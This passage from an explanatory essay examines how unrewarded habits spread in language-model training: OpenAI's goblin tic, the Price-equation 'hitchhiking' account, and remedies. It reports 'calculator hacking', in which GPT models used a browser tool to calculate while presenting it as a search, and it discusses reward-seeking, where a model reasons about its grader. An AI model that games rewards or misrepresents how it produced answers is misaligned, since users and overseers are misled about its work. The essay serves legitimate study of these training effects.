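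However, a third of the mentions came from answers without the Nerdy personality, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer over training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each. If the rate with the personality doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, for instance, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and an update that makes a word more likely after one instruction can make it more likely after others.

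OpenAI also describes a loop that could strengthen the habit from one stage of training to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. The model therefore writes about goblins more often.
4. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text.
5. The fine-tuned model produces goblins even more readily.

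A simplified calculation shows how the reward and the reused answers interact in this loop. Suppose that half of the examples for each new model come from the previous one, that the other half contain no goblins, and that a new model initially mentions goblins at the same rate as its examples. If the reward then triples that rate, it grows by half with each model, from 2 per cent to 3 and then 4.5. If the developers remove the reward but keep reusing answers, the rate halves with each model, from 2 per cent to 1 and then 0.5, so several later models still have the habit.

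OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterwards. OpenAI then removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned such creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics.

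OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins. The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI has published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

The evidence that the habit spread beyond its reward is good, because OpenAI measured both kinds of answer over the same training. The evidence on the loop is weaker. GPT-5.5's data show that reused answers contained the words, but OpenAI reports no comparison in which it removed only the reward or only the reused answers, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

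### A calculator disguised as a search

GPT-5.1 also introduced a habit its makers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use this habit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to test whether a developer can forecast such behaviour.

The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts them off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts how often the new model misbehaves. This procedure would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2. This was the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked.

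Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to a change in what users asked. They suspect the main difference was the software that generated the replies, which they have since changed. A habit that involves a tool may thus be rare in a test but 20 times as common in use, even with the same model and similar requests.

They explain the forecasting error but don't name a reward that produced calculator hacking. They classify it as reward hacking, which implies that some reward favoured it during training. Without knowing which reward that was and where it applied, we can't say whether the habit spread to places where it was never rewarded, as the goblins did, or whether the model was just doing what it was rewarded for.

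### How an unrewarded trait spreads

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They point out that discussion of this question relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and propose a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that measures the training pressures behind a change. They tested it on several training pipelines and models.

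Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for such a change that is short enough to work through. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies the probability of that answer. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, ω averages 1. The trait's frequency is the average of s before the update and the average of ωs after it. The change is therefore

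average of ωs − average of s = Cov(ω, s)

which is the covariance of ω and s. Evolutionary biologists know this as the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait spreads through a population. It has a second term for cases where the same answer's trait score changes during training, but this term is zero for any trait that one can read off the text.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are playful, and that "goblin" appears in 18 per cent of the playful answers and 2 per cent of the others, or 10 per cent overall. An update that rewards playfulness multiplies the probability of each playful answer by 1.2 and that of each other answer by 0.8. The word's new frequency is

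0.5 × 1.2 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116

The word's frequency has risen by 1.6 percentage points, although the reward depended only on playfulness. If the word had been equally common in both kinds of answer, its frequency would have stayed at 10 per cent.

Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. To test the formula, they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each question came with a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model on 512 other questions.

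The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion when the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training. If they had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end, as in a model trained without suggestions. A suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a random pick from four options, so copying it earns no extra reward. The formula's total change over 100 updates differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition.

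This repeats the pattern of the keys-and-chests experiment, with copying in place of key collecting. The training reward was correct, but an easier behaviour was correlated with it, and the model kept that behaviour when it no longer earned reward.

A second test tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a model during training on maths problems. Patterns that initially accompanied correct answers generally grew stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally grew weaker, mostly within the first five updates.

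The formula accounts for how a habit grows during training. In the key mazes, the agent could open more chests in episodes where it collected more keys, so the covariance between key collecting and reward was presumably positive. But the formula doesn't apply to the agent's behavior in the test mazes, because its policy was no longer changing.

The goblin mentions outside the Nerdy personality show a different limit of the equation. One can calculate the covariance for those answers too, and it would have been positive as mentions rose. But no personality reward scored those answers, so ω must have changed there because of updates made on other answers, through the parameters they share. Soubki and colleagues make clear that their equation can account for such changes afterward but can't forecast them.

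### Separating the means from the end

The most direct remedy for key collecting is to train in mazes where it doesn't increase reward. In the coin game, moving the coin to a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and moving it more often helped further. Similar training was slower to work in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and tried larger and larger regions, but agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

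A few levels that reveal the habit may provide too weak a training signal to correct it. If the habit lowers the agent's return by 0.3 in mazes with surplus keys, and these make up 2 per cent of training, it lowers the average return by only 0.006. Minimax regret addresses this by minimising the worst-case regret instead of maximising the average return. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets, so a method that selects high-regret mazes will train more often on those with surplus keys.

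Variety in training only helps if the habit and the intended behaviour earn different rewards. Adding ordinary conversations to ChatGPT's training would have done little to reduce its mentions of goblins unless some reward in those conversations was lower for answers that mentioned them.

*Physics of RL*, a toy model published online, suggests that varied training environments can also favour a different habit, called reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts spread over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets practised in about 100 attempts, while reasoning about the grader may help in all of them and improve with every attempt. In the simulations, adding environments let reward-seeking win even when it started out rarer.

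The result depends on assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it carries over to new environments at least as well as the local tricks do. The post warns against taking the details seriously. In real models, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reward-seeking rose during training, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated their test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. So far, the case for avoiding varied training is weak, but there is reason to test for reward-seeking when using it.

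### Removing the reward, the examples or the trait

Key collecting had no stray reward that a designer could remove, but the goblin habit did. Removing that reward stops further encouragement of the habit, though it doesn't undo what the model has learned or remove the goblins from answers that developers have already saved as examples.

Filtering out those examples is the natural complement, but it requires a list of what to look for, and OpenAI's list grew from two creatures to at least six. Filtering out every mention of an animal would also have removed good examples, because most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

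A word filter can't catch a trait that is passed on without words that refer to it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass to a model through a judge's scores, though the signal in its experiments was small. The models wrote lists of numbers or syllables, and when the animal in question was the elephant, a rule rejected lists that contained the opening letters of "elephant". In some runs, the rule mostly rejected lists that had reached "eleven", which starts with the same letters.

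Auditing the rewards worked well for the goblins because it identified a specific cause. The audit compares outputs for the same task, so differences between tasks don't distort the result. It can't show whether a grader rewards the word itself or something else about the answers that contain it, such as their playfulness. Replacing only the word and scoring the answer again would distinguish the two. It is harder to know which trait to audit. "Goblin" was included in the first check because one researcher had noticed it, and OpenAI still took several months to find the reward.

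Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training and not just at the end. If a trait is growing, they suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r = r_task − λ × s

They haven't tested this. The penalty is itself an auxiliary reward, so a designer can set its weight too high, and the detector it depends on may be wrong. As with the format reward in the previous section, a small λ gives little protection under GRPO when the task rewards in a group tie. If the detector then misclassifies a biology answer about frogs as a verbal tic, training pushes the model away from a good answer at full strength.

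### What the habits cost

It is unknown how often habits like these lower task performance, because most of the studies measure how often the habit occurs, not how much harm it does. OpenAI reports how often its models mentioned goblins but not whether users got worse answers. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in 0.035 per cent of turns in the traffic they studied, so it caused wrong answers in at most that share of turns. The sums may well have been right, in which case the harm is that users were misled about where the answers came from.

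The loss is clearest in the arithmetic experiment, since a model that follows almost every wrong suggestion gets almost all of those questions wrong. The habit may also have reduced reward in training, because a model that always copies suggestions that are right half the time can't score above 50 per cent. Whether it would have scored higher without the suggestions depends on how much arithmetic such a small model could have learned.

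By the first section's test, the goblin habit would count as dominance only if the model did worse at its tasks than one trained the same way without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI has not published that comparison.
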